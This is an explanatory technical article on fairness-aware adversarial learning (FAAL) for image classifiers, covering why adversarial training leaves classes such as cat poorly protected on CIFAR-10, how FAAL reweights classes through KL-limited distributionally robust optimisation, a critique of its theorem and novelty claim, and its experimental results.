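# Fairness-aware adversarial learning by Wenjie Ruan and colleagues, and the uneven robustness of image classes

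## Why adversarial training protects some classes better than others

Fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL) is a way of training image classifiers so that no category of image is much easier to attack than the rest. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) introduced it at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Yanghao Zhang, the first author, wrote the paper with Tianle Zhang, Ronghui Mu, Xiaowei Huang and Wenjie Ruan, the corresponding author. All five were then at the University of Liverpool.

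Fairness-aware adversarial learning addresses a side effect of adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks on classifiers. A model trained this way can have a respectable average score under attack and still leave one or two classes nearly undefended. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driving system that is robust on inanimate objects but vulnerable on the class "human". Researchers call even protection across classes "robust fairness". The classes are categories such as cat and ship, so the term does not refer to fairness between groups of people.

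### Attacks and the standard defence

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. No pixel value may change by more than a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε. The main experiments use ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for brightness.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding such changes. The attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its prediction is. The attacker then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats the process. Training commonly uses ten steps of 2/255 each, and tests often use 20 steps or more.

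Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. At each update the training program attacks the current model and then adjusts the model to classify the attacked images correctly. With PGD as the attack, this is PGD-AT, the standard form. As a formula it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

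Here x is an image, y its correct label, P the distribution of the training data, δ the change to the image, f the model with parameters θ, and ℓ the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary learning. The expectation 𝔼 averages over all images regardless of class, so the formula does not reward even results across classes, and a lower loss on ships can offset a higher one on cats.

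TRADES, a widely used variant, splits the loss in two. One part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The other is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the model's predictions before and after the attack:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big( \ell_{CE}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big)$$

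The number β sets the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and stability under attack.

Researchers test robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are automated versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that flips the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so a model's AutoAttack score is usually a few points below its PGD score.

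### Seven ships in ten, two cats in ten

CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, split equally among ten classes. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on this dataset. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the model still classified 71.9% of ships correctly, but only 21.2% of cats. A shortage of cat images cannot explain this gap of 50.7 percentage points.

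Ordinary training leaves a much smaller gap between classes on clean (unaltered) images than adversarial training does. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, report an average clean accuracy of 94.57% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 86.30% for its worst class. After adversarial training the figures were 84.03% and 63.90%, so the gap between the average and the worst class grew from about 8 points to 20. Zhang and colleagues call the problem absent without adversarial training, which is a little too strong given the 8-point gap. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, instead describe the existing disparity as "amplified". Under a PGD attack, the ordinarily trained model scored 0% overall, so its classes were even only because it had no robustness in any of them.

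Four measures of the disparity are in use.

- **Worst-class robust accuracy** is the robust accuracy of the lowest-scoring class.
- **Average minus worst** is the distance between that figure and the average over all classes. Zhang and colleagues define the robust fairness problem by this gap.
- **Normalized standard deviation (NSD)** is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their average. Lower is better.
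- **Worst-10% accuracy** is the mean over the lowest-scoring tenth of the classes. It suits datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with only 100 test images each. The worst class there often scores 1% to 3%, so a single image can change the ranking of two methods.

The measures can give conflicting results. The table shows three ResNet-18 models that Zhao and colleagues tested with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. BAT (balance adversarial training) is a 2023 method that adjusts the strength of the training attack for each class.

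| Training method | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | Average minus worst | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.44 | 16.80 | 29.64 | 0.385 |
| TRADES | 48.17 | 25.90 | 22.27 | 0.350 |
| BAT | 48.18 | 20.70 | 27.48 | 0.341 |

TRADES and BAT have nearly the same average. BAT is more even by NSD, but its worst class is more than five points lower than that of TRADES. NSD covers all ten classes, so moderate improvements in the middle classes can outweigh a bad result in the worst one. The worst-class column is more relevant when the concern is an attacker who picks the weakest class.

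The cat result appears to hold across networks. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (April 2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four. Automobile was the strongest in ten. The models were trained in quite different ways, which suggests that the cause is something in the images themselves.

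For each image, GF-Score takes the probability the model gives to the right class, subtracts the highest probability it gives to a wrong one, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by √(π/2), about 1.25. The result is a certified lower bound on the change needed to flip the prediction, measured by the change's total length across all pixels. The class score is the average of these bounds. Because no attack takes place, a cat score of 0.2 has no direct relation to the 21.2% accuracy under attack given above.

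Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to be less even, but they support this with a plot and give no coefficient. The two correlations they give for CIFAR-10, 0.662 and 0.871, measure how well the score reproduces RobustBench's ranking before and after a calibration step. Their per-model figures yield a rank correlation of about 0.90 between a model's overall score and the gap between its best and worst classes. But the correlation is about −0.81 when unevenness is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is relative to the average, so by that measure more robust models tend to be more even.

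The model labelled Wu2020 has the smallest gap between its best and worst classes, 0.11, and Augustin2020 has the largest, 0.43. But Augustin2020's weakest class scores 0.218, higher than Wu2020's strongest class at 0.158. Wu2020's classes score similarly mainly because all its certified bounds are low. The finding therefore holds for absolute gaps but reverses for relative ones, and it is not a reason to prefer the less robust model.

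### Hard classes and near neighbours

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, named the problem and offered the first explanation for it, which is that some classes are harder to begin with and adversarial training makes them harder still. They support this by comparing errors on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training. Before it, the robust error is 100% for every class, because the attack fools an ordinarily trained model on every image.

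| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training (%) | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Clean error, adversarial training (%) | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Robust error, adversarial training (%) | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Adversarial training raises the error on clean images of cats by 23.5 percentage points, the largest increase for any class, yet cats gain the least protection from it. The error on clean images of ships rises by only 2.9 points, and ships gain more than three times as much protection as cats.

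To show why this might happen, Xu and colleagues analysed a toy problem with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points, where the harder class is more spread out. In a one-dimensional example, the hard class is centred on +2 with variance 2 and the easy class on −2 with variance 1. The cut-off that minimises average error is about −0.22, and it misclassifies 5.8% of the hard class and 3.8% of the easy one. If an attacker can move every point by up to 0.5, the worst attack pushes each cloud 0.5 towards the other, so training for robustness means finding the best cut-off for clouds centred on +1.5 and −1.5. That cut-off is about −0.10, closer to the hard class than before. On clean data it misclassifies 6.9% of the hard class and 2.9% of the easy one. The average clean error rises only from 4.8% to 4.9%, but the gap between the two classes' error rates doubles.

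The theorem is sound, but it covers only a linear classifier on two idealised clusters of data, and real networks behave differently in at least one way. Adversarial training improves accuracy on clean data for the easy class in the toy problem, whereas the error on cars more than triples in the CIFAR-10 table. The model therefore accounts for the direction of the disparity between classes, but not for the general loss of accuracy that comes with robustness.

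It also leaves open what makes a class hard. A rival answer is that classes are hard when they resemble others in the dataset, as cats resemble dogs. Zhi and colleagues, whose paper also proposes a reweighting method called CODAT, made a two-dimensional map of how an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 represents the test images in its last hidden layer. Cats lie near dogs, birds and deer and far from automobiles and trucks. When they attacked a robust model and counted the wrong labels it gave, the errors clustered among cat, dog, bird, deer and frog. These results fit the explanation well, but they are correlational, and Zhi and colleagues acknowledge that maps of this type can distort distances.

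In a more telling experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one robust model on cats, horses, deer, dogs and birds, and another on cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars, using the same cat images for both. Cat was the weakest of the five classes among animals and the strongest among vehicles, so the cat images alone cannot explain why cats are hard to protect. In two-class tests with birds, bird accuracy rose and the gap shrank as the other class became more distant, from deer to horse to truck.

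Lee and colleagues also compared the two explanations directly. Across the ten classes, robust accuracy tracked a class's average distance from the others and showed no visible relation to its internal variance, which defines difficulty in Xu and colleagues' model. This is evidence against variance as the main driver, but it is limited by having only ten data points. They also measured both quantities in the internal features of a model that had already been through adversarial training. A network that has failed to separate cats from dogs will place them close together, so the short distance is partly a result of the failure it is meant to explain. The experiment that swapped companion classes does not have this weakness.

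The two accounts also overlap more than the dispute suggests. In the toy problem, the attack pulls the class centres together, and classes that start close have the least distance to lose. Lee and colleagues proved a matching result for the same kind of clouds: moving the centres farther apart lowers the hard class's error and narrows the gap in error between the classes. Similarity between classes seems to be the better guide to which ones will suffer. Zhang and colleagues describe the cause differently again, as a shift that the perturbations produce in the distribution of classes.

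### Attempts before FAAL

Most remedies change how much each class counts in training, how strong an attack it faces, or both.

**Fair robust learning (FRL)**, from Xu and colleagues, fine-tunes an already robust model. It holds back 300 training images per class as a validation set and measures each class's errors on them. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance of 5 or 7 points, FRL raises the class's weight in the loss, enlarges its perturbation budget, or does both. The larger budget matters because when Xu and colleagues increased only the weight on attack-related errors for deer, those errors fell but clean errors on deer rose.

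**Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA)**, which Zeming Wei and colleagues published in 2023, trains a model from scratch. It gives each class its own perturbation budget and strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps predictions stable. CFA adjusts both according to how well the model did on that class in the previous epoch (one full pass through the training data). It also averages the model's parameters during training, but includes a new version only if its results on a validation set pass a threshold.

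**Worst-class adversarial training (WAT)**, by Boqi Li and Weiwei Liu (2023), replaces the average loss over classes with the loss of the worst class. It treats training as a game between the model and an opponent that chooses the class weights. After each epoch, Hedge, a standard algorithm for such games, shifts weight towards the classes with the highest validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues point out that FRL, CFA and WAT all need an extra validation set and update their class settings only once per epoch. FRL sets aside 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for this set. The slow updates matter if, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the balance between classes changes from one small batch of images to the next.

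**Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA)**, from Lee and colleagues, came out in the same year as FAAL and builds on the resemblance account. It trains normally for 70 epochs, then records the average probability that the model assigns to each label for attacked images of each class. For each pair of classes, it moves weight from the easier class to the harder one. The amount is the probability of mistaking the harder class for the easier one, multiplied by the easier class's probability of being classified correctly. Suppose attacked cat images receive an average probability of 0.20 for "dog" and 0.02 for "ship", while dog and ship images receive 0.50 and 0.75 for their own labels. DAFA then moves 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 from dog to cat, but only 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 from ship to cat, even though ship is the easier class. The final weights scale both a class's ordinary loss and its perturbation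 budget.

DAFA needs no validation set and computes its weights once, after the warm-up. Added to TRADES on CIFAR-10, it raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average from 49.8% to 49.1%, under an attack suite comparable to AutoAttack. This further supports the idea that a weak class's low robustness comes mostly from confusion with the classes closest to it.

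## How FAAL sets the class weights

Like most of the earlier remedies, FAAL gives more weight to classes on which the model does badly, but it gets the weights by solving an optimisation problem instead of using a hand-made rule. Zhang and colleagues assume the gap arises because adversarial perturbations shift the distribution of classes in an unknown way, and a model that treats all classes alike overfits as a result. Since the shift isn't known in advance, they reason that the model should train for the worst shift within some limit.

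This assumption is hard to take literally. Attacking a picture of a cat does not change its label, so a tenth of CIFAR-10's images are cats both before and after the attack. The attack instead changes how hard each class is to classify. There is also evidence that the unevenness does not start with adversarial training. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model with perturbations of several sizes and found that its robust accuracy was already uneven across classes. They conclude that the unevenness is a feature of the dataset and that adversarial training amplifies it. FAAL can work even if the assumption is wrong, because extra weight on a weak class may help regardless of why the class is weak.

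### From the average to a limited worst case

When every class has the same number of images, ordinary adversarial training minimises the plain average of the class losses:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} L_c(\theta), \qquad L_c(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

C is the number of classes, P_c the distribution of images in class c, and L_c the expected loss of that class under attack.

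Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set of possible ones and minimises the loss for the worst member of the set. In group DRO, the set consists of all mixtures of some predefined groups, which here are the classes:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w\in\Delta_C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,L_c(\theta)$$

Δ_C is the set of all lists of C non-negative weights that sum to one. For a given model, the worst mixture puts all the weight on the class with the highest loss. If cats have a loss of 2.0 and the other nine classes 1.9, cats get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. Group DRO over classes therefore minimises the loss of the worst class. WAT does essentially the same, but it also considers the overall average loss alongside the losses of the individual classes.

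Zhang and colleagues reject this objective as too pessimistic and cite two earlier results. Both concern ordinary training, and neither quite supports their remedy.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied an adversary that reweights individual training examples, within a limit on the divergence from equal weights. They proved that if the loss counts errors, the worst-case loss ranks models in the same order as the average loss, as long as the worst case stays below 100% error. The adversary shifts as much weight as it can onto the misclassified examples, and how much it can shift depends only on how many there are. The model with the fewest errors therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so DRO has no advantage over minimizing the average error.

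This result does not carry over to class weights. Two models might each misclassify half of all images, one evenly across classes and the other mostly in cats, dogs and birds. An adversary that reweights individual images can do equal damage to both, but one that must give all images in a class the same weight can do more damage to the uneven model. The theorem therefore does not apply because the weights are grouped by class. Tightening the limit on the weights would not avoid the theorem, because Hu and colleagues already allow for such a limit, including one measured by KL divergence.

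The other result, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), is that the weights have almost no effect when a large network fits its training data perfectly, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. The weak groups do badly only on new data. Stronger regularisation fixed this in their experiments and raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the weights as an alternative to heavy regularisation, but a limit does not help when all the training losses are near zero.

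The limit does keep every class in training. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from equal weights U with the KL divergence and cap it at τ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U,w)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ln\frac{1/C}{w_c}\;\le\;\tau$$

The divergence is zero when all weights are equal and grows without bound as any weight approaches zero, so no class can drop out altogether. With this limit the full objective becomes

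$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\substack{w\in\Delta_C\\ \mathrm{KL}(U,w)\le\tau}}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this a min-max-max problem and solve it in three phases. The inner maximisation (the attack) and the outer minimisation (the model update) are the same as in ordinary adversarial training. Between them, FAAL adds a maximisation that finds the worst-case class weights.

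### One batch of training

For every batch of images, FAAL goes through five steps.

1. Attack each image with PGD, using the current model.
2. Compute the margin loss of each attacked image, which is the highest probability the model gives to a wrong class minus the probability it gives to the right one. Average these values by class to get one number, m_c, per class.
3. Find the weights w that maximise Σ w_c m_c while keeping KL(U,w) within τ. This is a small convex problem with one unknown per class, and a standard solver handles it.
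4. Multiply each attacked image's cross-entropy loss by C times the weight of its class, and average over the batch.
5. Update the model's parameters to reduce that average.

The factor C in step 4 keeps the overall scale of the loss unchanged. When τ = 0, only equal weights of 1/C satisfy the limit. Every image then has a multiplier of 1, so the procedure is ordinary adversarial training.

The loop resembles an earlier one in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* by Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023). Their method also runs PGD on each batch, finds the worst-case weights within a KL limit and then updates the model. But it gives each image its own weight, and it is meant to stop adversarially trained models from overfitting. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as their source for DRO with KL divergence.

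Step 2 uses margin loss because cross-entropy is a poor measure of how well the model has learned a class. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class. If an attacked image of a cat gets a probability of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.60 for "dog", the model misclassifies it, with a cross-entropy of 0.92 and a margin loss of +0.20. If an attacked image of a truck gets 0.15 for "truck" and about 0.094 for each of the other nine classes, the model classifies it correctly, with a margin loss of −0.06, but the cross-entropy is 1.90, about twice that of the cat. Weights based on cross-entropy would therefore favour trucks over cats, even though the model misclassified the cat.

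Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so one confidently misclassified image can dominate a class average that includes a dozen others. Margin loss stays between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues give both reasons for using margin loss and report that it works better in practice.

Small batches cause another problem. A batch of 128 has about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it has none from about 28 of the 100 classes and, on average, fewer than two from each of the others, so the weight of a class that is present often depends on a single image. Zhang and colleagues set the margin loss of a missing class to −1, the lowest possible value, so that the class gets as little weight as possible.

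### Ten classes, one of them harder

To see how strong the weighting is, suppose a batch has ten classes, nine with the same average margin loss and one with a higher average, and τ is 0.5, the default on CIFAR-10. The figures below are calculated from the published formula, not reported by Zhang and colleagues.

If the hard class has weight a, each of the others has (1 − a)/9, and the limit becomes

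$$\frac{1}{10}\ln\frac{0.1}{a}+\frac{9}{10}\ln\frac{0.1}{(1-a)/9}=0.5$$

The solution above 0.1 is a ≈ 0.575. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the answer changes if the two arguments swap places.

| Rule | Weight of the hard class (%) | Weight of each other class (%) | Multiplier for a hard-class image | Multiplier for any other image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (τ = 0) | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
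| KL(w,U) ≤ 0.5, arguments reversed | 49.5 | 5.6 | 4.95 | 0.56 |
| KL(U,w) ≤ 0.5, as printed | 57.5 | 4.7 | 5.75 | 0.47 |
| Group DRO (no limit) | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

At the default setting, an image of the hard class can count about 12 times as much as any other image. This weighting is closer to worst-class training than the word "limit" might suggest.

The size of the gap between the classes does not appear anywhere in the calculation. The hard class gets 57.5% whether its margin loss is higher by 0.5 or by 0.001. The reason is that Σ w_c m_c is linear in w. A linear function has no peak inside the permitted region, so its maximum lies on the boundary, and the solver uses up the whole of τ unless all the class losses are exactly equal. The general solution shows the same thing:

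$$w_c=\frac{\lambda}{C\,(\nu-m_c)}$$

Here ν is slightly above the highest class loss, and λ is a scaling constant. The solver sets both so that the weights sum to one and the divergence equals τ. If all the gaps between the class losses shrink to a hundredth of their size, the gap between ν and the highest loss shrinks in the same proportion, and the weights do not change.

This probably explains much of a pattern that Zhang and colleagues plot. The weights that FAAL learned on CIFAR-10 vary a great deal from one batch to the next, but their average over training is higher for the classes that were weak to begin with. Chance alone would produce large swings, though Zhang and colleagues treat them as a benefit of updating the weights in every batch. If the margin losses of single images have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 13 of them has a standard error of about 0.14. Even if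 all ten classes were equally hard, one would have the highest average loss in each batch, and FAAL would move the weights as far as τ allows. The higher average weights for the weak classes suggest that most of this noise cancels out over many batches.

If FAAL penalised the divergence instead of setting a fixed limit on it, small gaps would produce small changes in the weights. Zhi and colleagues, whose method CODAT uses a different limit, argue against such penalties because they usually fix a multiplier in advance, whereas a true DRO problem would optimise it.

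### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem:

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FAAL}}>\mathcal{L}\big)\;\ge\;1-e^{-\tau n+O(n)}$$

L_FAAL is the loss under the worst permitted weights on the n observed samples, and L is the average loss over classes on test data with an unknown class shift. The formula is meant to show that if the FAAL loss is low in training, the average loss on the test data will very probably be at least as low.

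Equal weights always satisfy the limit, so the maximum over permitted weights is never lower than the plain average on the same data. The probability statement matters only for data that differ from the training data.

As printed, though, the statement may be trivially true. O(n) means any term that grows no faster than a constant multiple of n. It could be 2τn, which would make the exponent positive, and the theorem would then guarantee only that a probability exceeds a negative number. The proof takes its key lemma partly from *From Data to Decisions* by Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), where the corresponding term is o(n), which becomes negligible relative to n. Bennouna and colleagues have O(1), a bounded term, in their version, so O(n) is almost certainly a mistake.

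Van Parys and colleagues also give a bound for finite samples. For C classes, the chance of failure is at most

$$(n+1)^{C}\,e^{-\tau n}$$

With ten classes and τ = 0.5, this bound falls below 1 at 91 samples and is about two in ten million at 128. With 100 classes and τ = 0.05, the default on CIFAR-100, it stays above 1 until about 19,800 samples. The lemma also requires the fixed distribution to be the first argument of the KL divergence, as it is in the printed KL(U,w).

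A larger problem remains after the exponent is corrected. The lemma concerns sampling error. If n independent samples are drawn from a distribution, the true distribution is probably close to the observed one. To derive Theorem 1 from this, Zhang and colleagues replace the observed distribution with equal class weights and the true one with w. But CIFAR-10 has equally sized classes by design, not as a result of random sampling. And if the class mix has shifted between training and use, the training data are not a sample from the new mix, so collecting more of them does not help.

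FAAL still has a simpler guarantee that doesn't involve probabilities. If the loss within each class stays the same and only the mix of classes changes, the FAAL loss is an upper bound on the loss for every mix within τ. At τ = 0.5, this includes a test set in which half the images are cats and the rest are evenly split, which has a divergence of 0.37, but not one with 70% cats, which has a divergence of 0.79. Requiring the loss within each class to stay the same is demanding, because adversarially trained models are known to do much worse on new images than on their training images. Reweighting cannot protect against cats in the test set being harder to classify than cats in the training set. Bennouna and colleagues avoid this restriction because their theorem covers changes in the images as well as the labels.

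The theorem also concerns margin loss, whereas the model trains on weighted cross-entropy, which can be below the plain average it is supposed to bound. In the earlier example, if every attacked cat looks like the misclassified cat and every other image looks like the correctly classified truck, the plain average cross-entropy is 1.80. FAAL puts 57.5% of the weight on cats, whose cross-entropy is lower, and this reduces the weighted loss to 1.33.

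The mismatch also affects the update. When the same loss sets the weights and trains the model, Danskin's theorem allows the program to treat the weights as fixed and still follow the gradient of the worst-case loss. Bennouna and colleagues rely on this. FAAL uses two different losses, so its update does not follow the gradient of the min-max-max formula for either of them. Zhang and colleagues say that the freedom to mix losses lets FAAL work with any form of adversarial training. That is a practical advantage, but it means the case for FAAL has to rest more on its experimental results than on Theorem 1.

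### Whether FAAL was the first to use DRO

Zhang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, FAAL is the first attempt to address robust fairness through DRO. The claim does not hold up. Pethick and colleagues released class focused online learning (CFOL) in February 2023, more than a year before CVPR 2024. Their abstract already describes "a min-max-max optimization formulation", and their objective is the worst-class loss under attack:

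$$\min_\theta\;\max_{y\in\{1,\dots,C\}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Pethick and colleagues rewrite this as a maximum over class weights and state that CFOL fits within DRO. They also derive CFOL's link to conditional value at risk, a standard DRO objective that averages only the largest losses. Zhi and colleagues also classify both CFOL and FAAL as DRO methods. Zhang and colleagues leave CFOL out of both their survey of related work and their comparisons.

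Unlike FAAL, CFOL keeps a running score for each class and draws training images more often from classes with high scores. After each draw it updates that class's score with an algorithm called Exp3, which requires only the loss of the class drawn. To stop any class from disappearing, CFOL mixes the learned distribution with a uniform one, in equal parts by default. With ten classes, each class therefore gets between 5% and 55% of the draws. FAAL's weights in the ten-class example, 4.7% and 57.5%, are almost the same, so at their default settings the two methods can shift about the same amount of weight to a single hard class. They differ mainly in speed, since CFOL's weights build up over many steps while FAAL computes new ones for every batch. Like FAAL, CFOL learns its weights from training losses and needs no validation set.

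CFOL also raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Under a 20-step PGD attack, worst-class accuracy rose from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rose from 12.6% to 20.7%. Over three runs, CFOL's worst-class accuracy under PGD averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the gain is larger than the variation between runs, though that variation is considerable.

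FAAL adapts an earlier use of DRO. It takes the KL-limited reweighting that Bennouna and colleagues used on single images, applies it to classes, and bases the weights on margin loss.

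## Running FAAL and what it achieved

FAAL can repair an already robust model or form part of training from the start. Zhang and colleagues tested both uses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and made their code public.

### Two procedures

Fine-tuning is the quick option and takes two epochs.

1. Take a model that has already been through adversarial training.
2. Set τ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 or 0.05 for CIFAR-100.
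3. Train for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.01, attacking the images and solving for new class weights in every batch.
4. Lower the learning rate to 0.001, train for a second epoch and stop.

Training a Preact-ResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) from scratch on CIFAR-10 takes 200 epochs, with batches of 128 images.

1. Run ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1.
2. After epoch 100, lower the learning rate to 0.01 and switch on the class weights with τ = 0.25. From here on, also keep a running average of the model's parameters, which makes the results more stable.
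3. After epoch 150, lower the learning rate to 0.001, raise τ to 0.5 and continue to epoch 200.

On CIFAR-100, training runs for 100 epochs. The weighting starts after epoch 75 with τ = 0.025, and τ rises to 0.05 after epoch 90. The late start makes sense because a model with no robustness in any class has no difference in robustness between classes to reduce.

The class weights take very little time to compute. On one NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card, an epoch of FAAL on CIFAR-10 with the small network took 2.69 minutes, compared with 2.63 for TRADES, 2.73 for FRL, 2.75 for CFA and 2.88 for WAT. If the rest of the work is the same, the solver adds about nine milliseconds per batch. FAAL saves much more time by running for fewer epochs. Two epochs of FAAL take about 5 minutes, while the 80 epochs that Zhang and colleagues gave FRL take about 218. Training from scratch takes about nine hours.

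### Fine-tuning a large network

The main experiment used WRN-34-10, a much larger network than ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues started from four robust models, one of them trained with MART, a method that puts extra emphasis on images the model misclassifies. They then applied FAAL with PGD-AT as its base, FAAL with both PGD-AT and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and FRL with tolerances of 5 and 7 points. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, with worst-class accuracy in brackets.

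| Starting model | Before (%) | FAAL (%) | FAAL with AWP (%) | FRL, 5 points (%) | FRL, 7 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.46 (24.40) | 50.81 (35.70) | 52.47 (36.90) | 46.97 (33.10) | 49.60 (31.70) |
| TRADES | 52.51 (23.20) | 50.91 (35.30) | 52.45 (35.40) | 49.97 (35.40) | 51.30 (34.60) |
| MART | 50.95 (22.00) | 48.63 (34.00) | 50.31 (36.40) | 49.19 (31.70) | 47.78 (30.30) |
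| TRADES-AWP | 56.18 (25.80) | 49.87 (30.60) | 53.93 (37.00) | 46.50 (27.70) | 46.53 (28.60) |

Starting from PGD-AT, FAAL cut the gap between the average and the worst class from 28.1 points to 15.1. That is a big change for two epochs of training, which take five minutes on a smaller network. FRL with the tighter tolerance has an even smaller gap, 13.9 points, but only because its average fell by 5.5 points. Its worst class is still 2.6 points below FAAL's.

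FAAL without AWP changed average clean accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.7 points across the four models, but it lowered average robust accuracy for all of them, by 6.3 points for TRADES-AWP and by 1.6 to 2.3 points for the other three. Zhang and colleagues' claim in the abstract that fine-tuning works "without compromising the overall clean and robust accuracies" is therefore fair for clean accuracy but too strong for robust accuracy.

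With AWP, the average held steady for the PGD-AT and TRADES models, but both had originally been trained without it. AWP usually raises robust accuracy by itself (the TRADES-AWP model starts 3.7 points above the TRADES one), so it may have offset the accuracy lost to the class weights. The TRADES-AWP model gives a better comparison because it had AWP both before and after. Its average fell by 2.3 points, while its worst class gained 11.2. That is still a good trade for anyone worried about the worst class, and it is closer to the wording of the paper's conclusion, "with little cost on average accuracy".

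FAAL's lead over FRL depends on the starting model. When both methods started from a TRADES-trained model, the worst class reached 35.30% with FAAL and 35.40% with FRL, a difference of one test image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FRL being built on TRADES.

On the small network, FAAL and FRL achieve similar results from either starting point, but FAAL needs only a fortieth of the epochs. Starting from PGD-AT, which scored 47.38% overall and 12.90% on its worst class, FAAL reached 45.51% and 31.10%, and FRL with the looser tolerance reached 45.57% and 30.00%. On clean images, FRL improved the worst class more, raising it from 55.80% to 71.90%, compared with 67.80% for FAAL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more capacity for complex training schemes, which is plausible, but two networks are too few to tell.

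Zhang and colleagues also adapted CFA and WAT to two-epoch fine-tuning of the large PGD-AT model. Worst-class robustness rose only slightly, from 24.40% to 24.70% with CFA and 25.20% with WAT. A small gain was almost inevitable for WAT, because it starts with equal weights and updates them once per epoch, so only the second epoch can use unequal weights. At the main setting in *WAT*, a class whose loss is higher by 1.0 gains about 10% in weight relative to the others at the first update. The test shows that WAT is unsuitable for very short runs, as its design already implied.

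Longer fine-tuning with FAAL did not improve robust accuracy. After 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.70%, 34.00%, 35.80% and 34.90%. But worst-class accuracy on clean images rose from 69.70% after two epochs, which was no improvement on the original model, to 75.00% after four. Fine-tuning for four epochs instead of two may be worthwhile if clean accuracy on the weak classes matters.

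### Training from scratch

The next table shows the small network after full training on CIFAR-10. The subscript names the base method.

| Method | AutoAttack average (worst class) (%) | Clean average (worst class) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.38 (12.90) | 82.72 (55.80) |
| TRADES | 49.05 (20.70) | 82.54 (66.10) |
| CFA<sub>TRADES</sub> | 50.10 (26.50) | 80.36 (66.20) |
| WAT<sub>TRADES</sub> | 46.16 (30.70) | 80.37 (66.00) |
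| FAAL<sub>AT</sub> | 49.10 (33.70) | 82.20 (62.90) |
| FAAL<sub>TRADES</sub> | 48.48 (33.60) | 81.62 (68.90) |
| FAAL<sub>TRADES-AWP</sub> | 48.08 (35.00) | 82.19 (72.00) |

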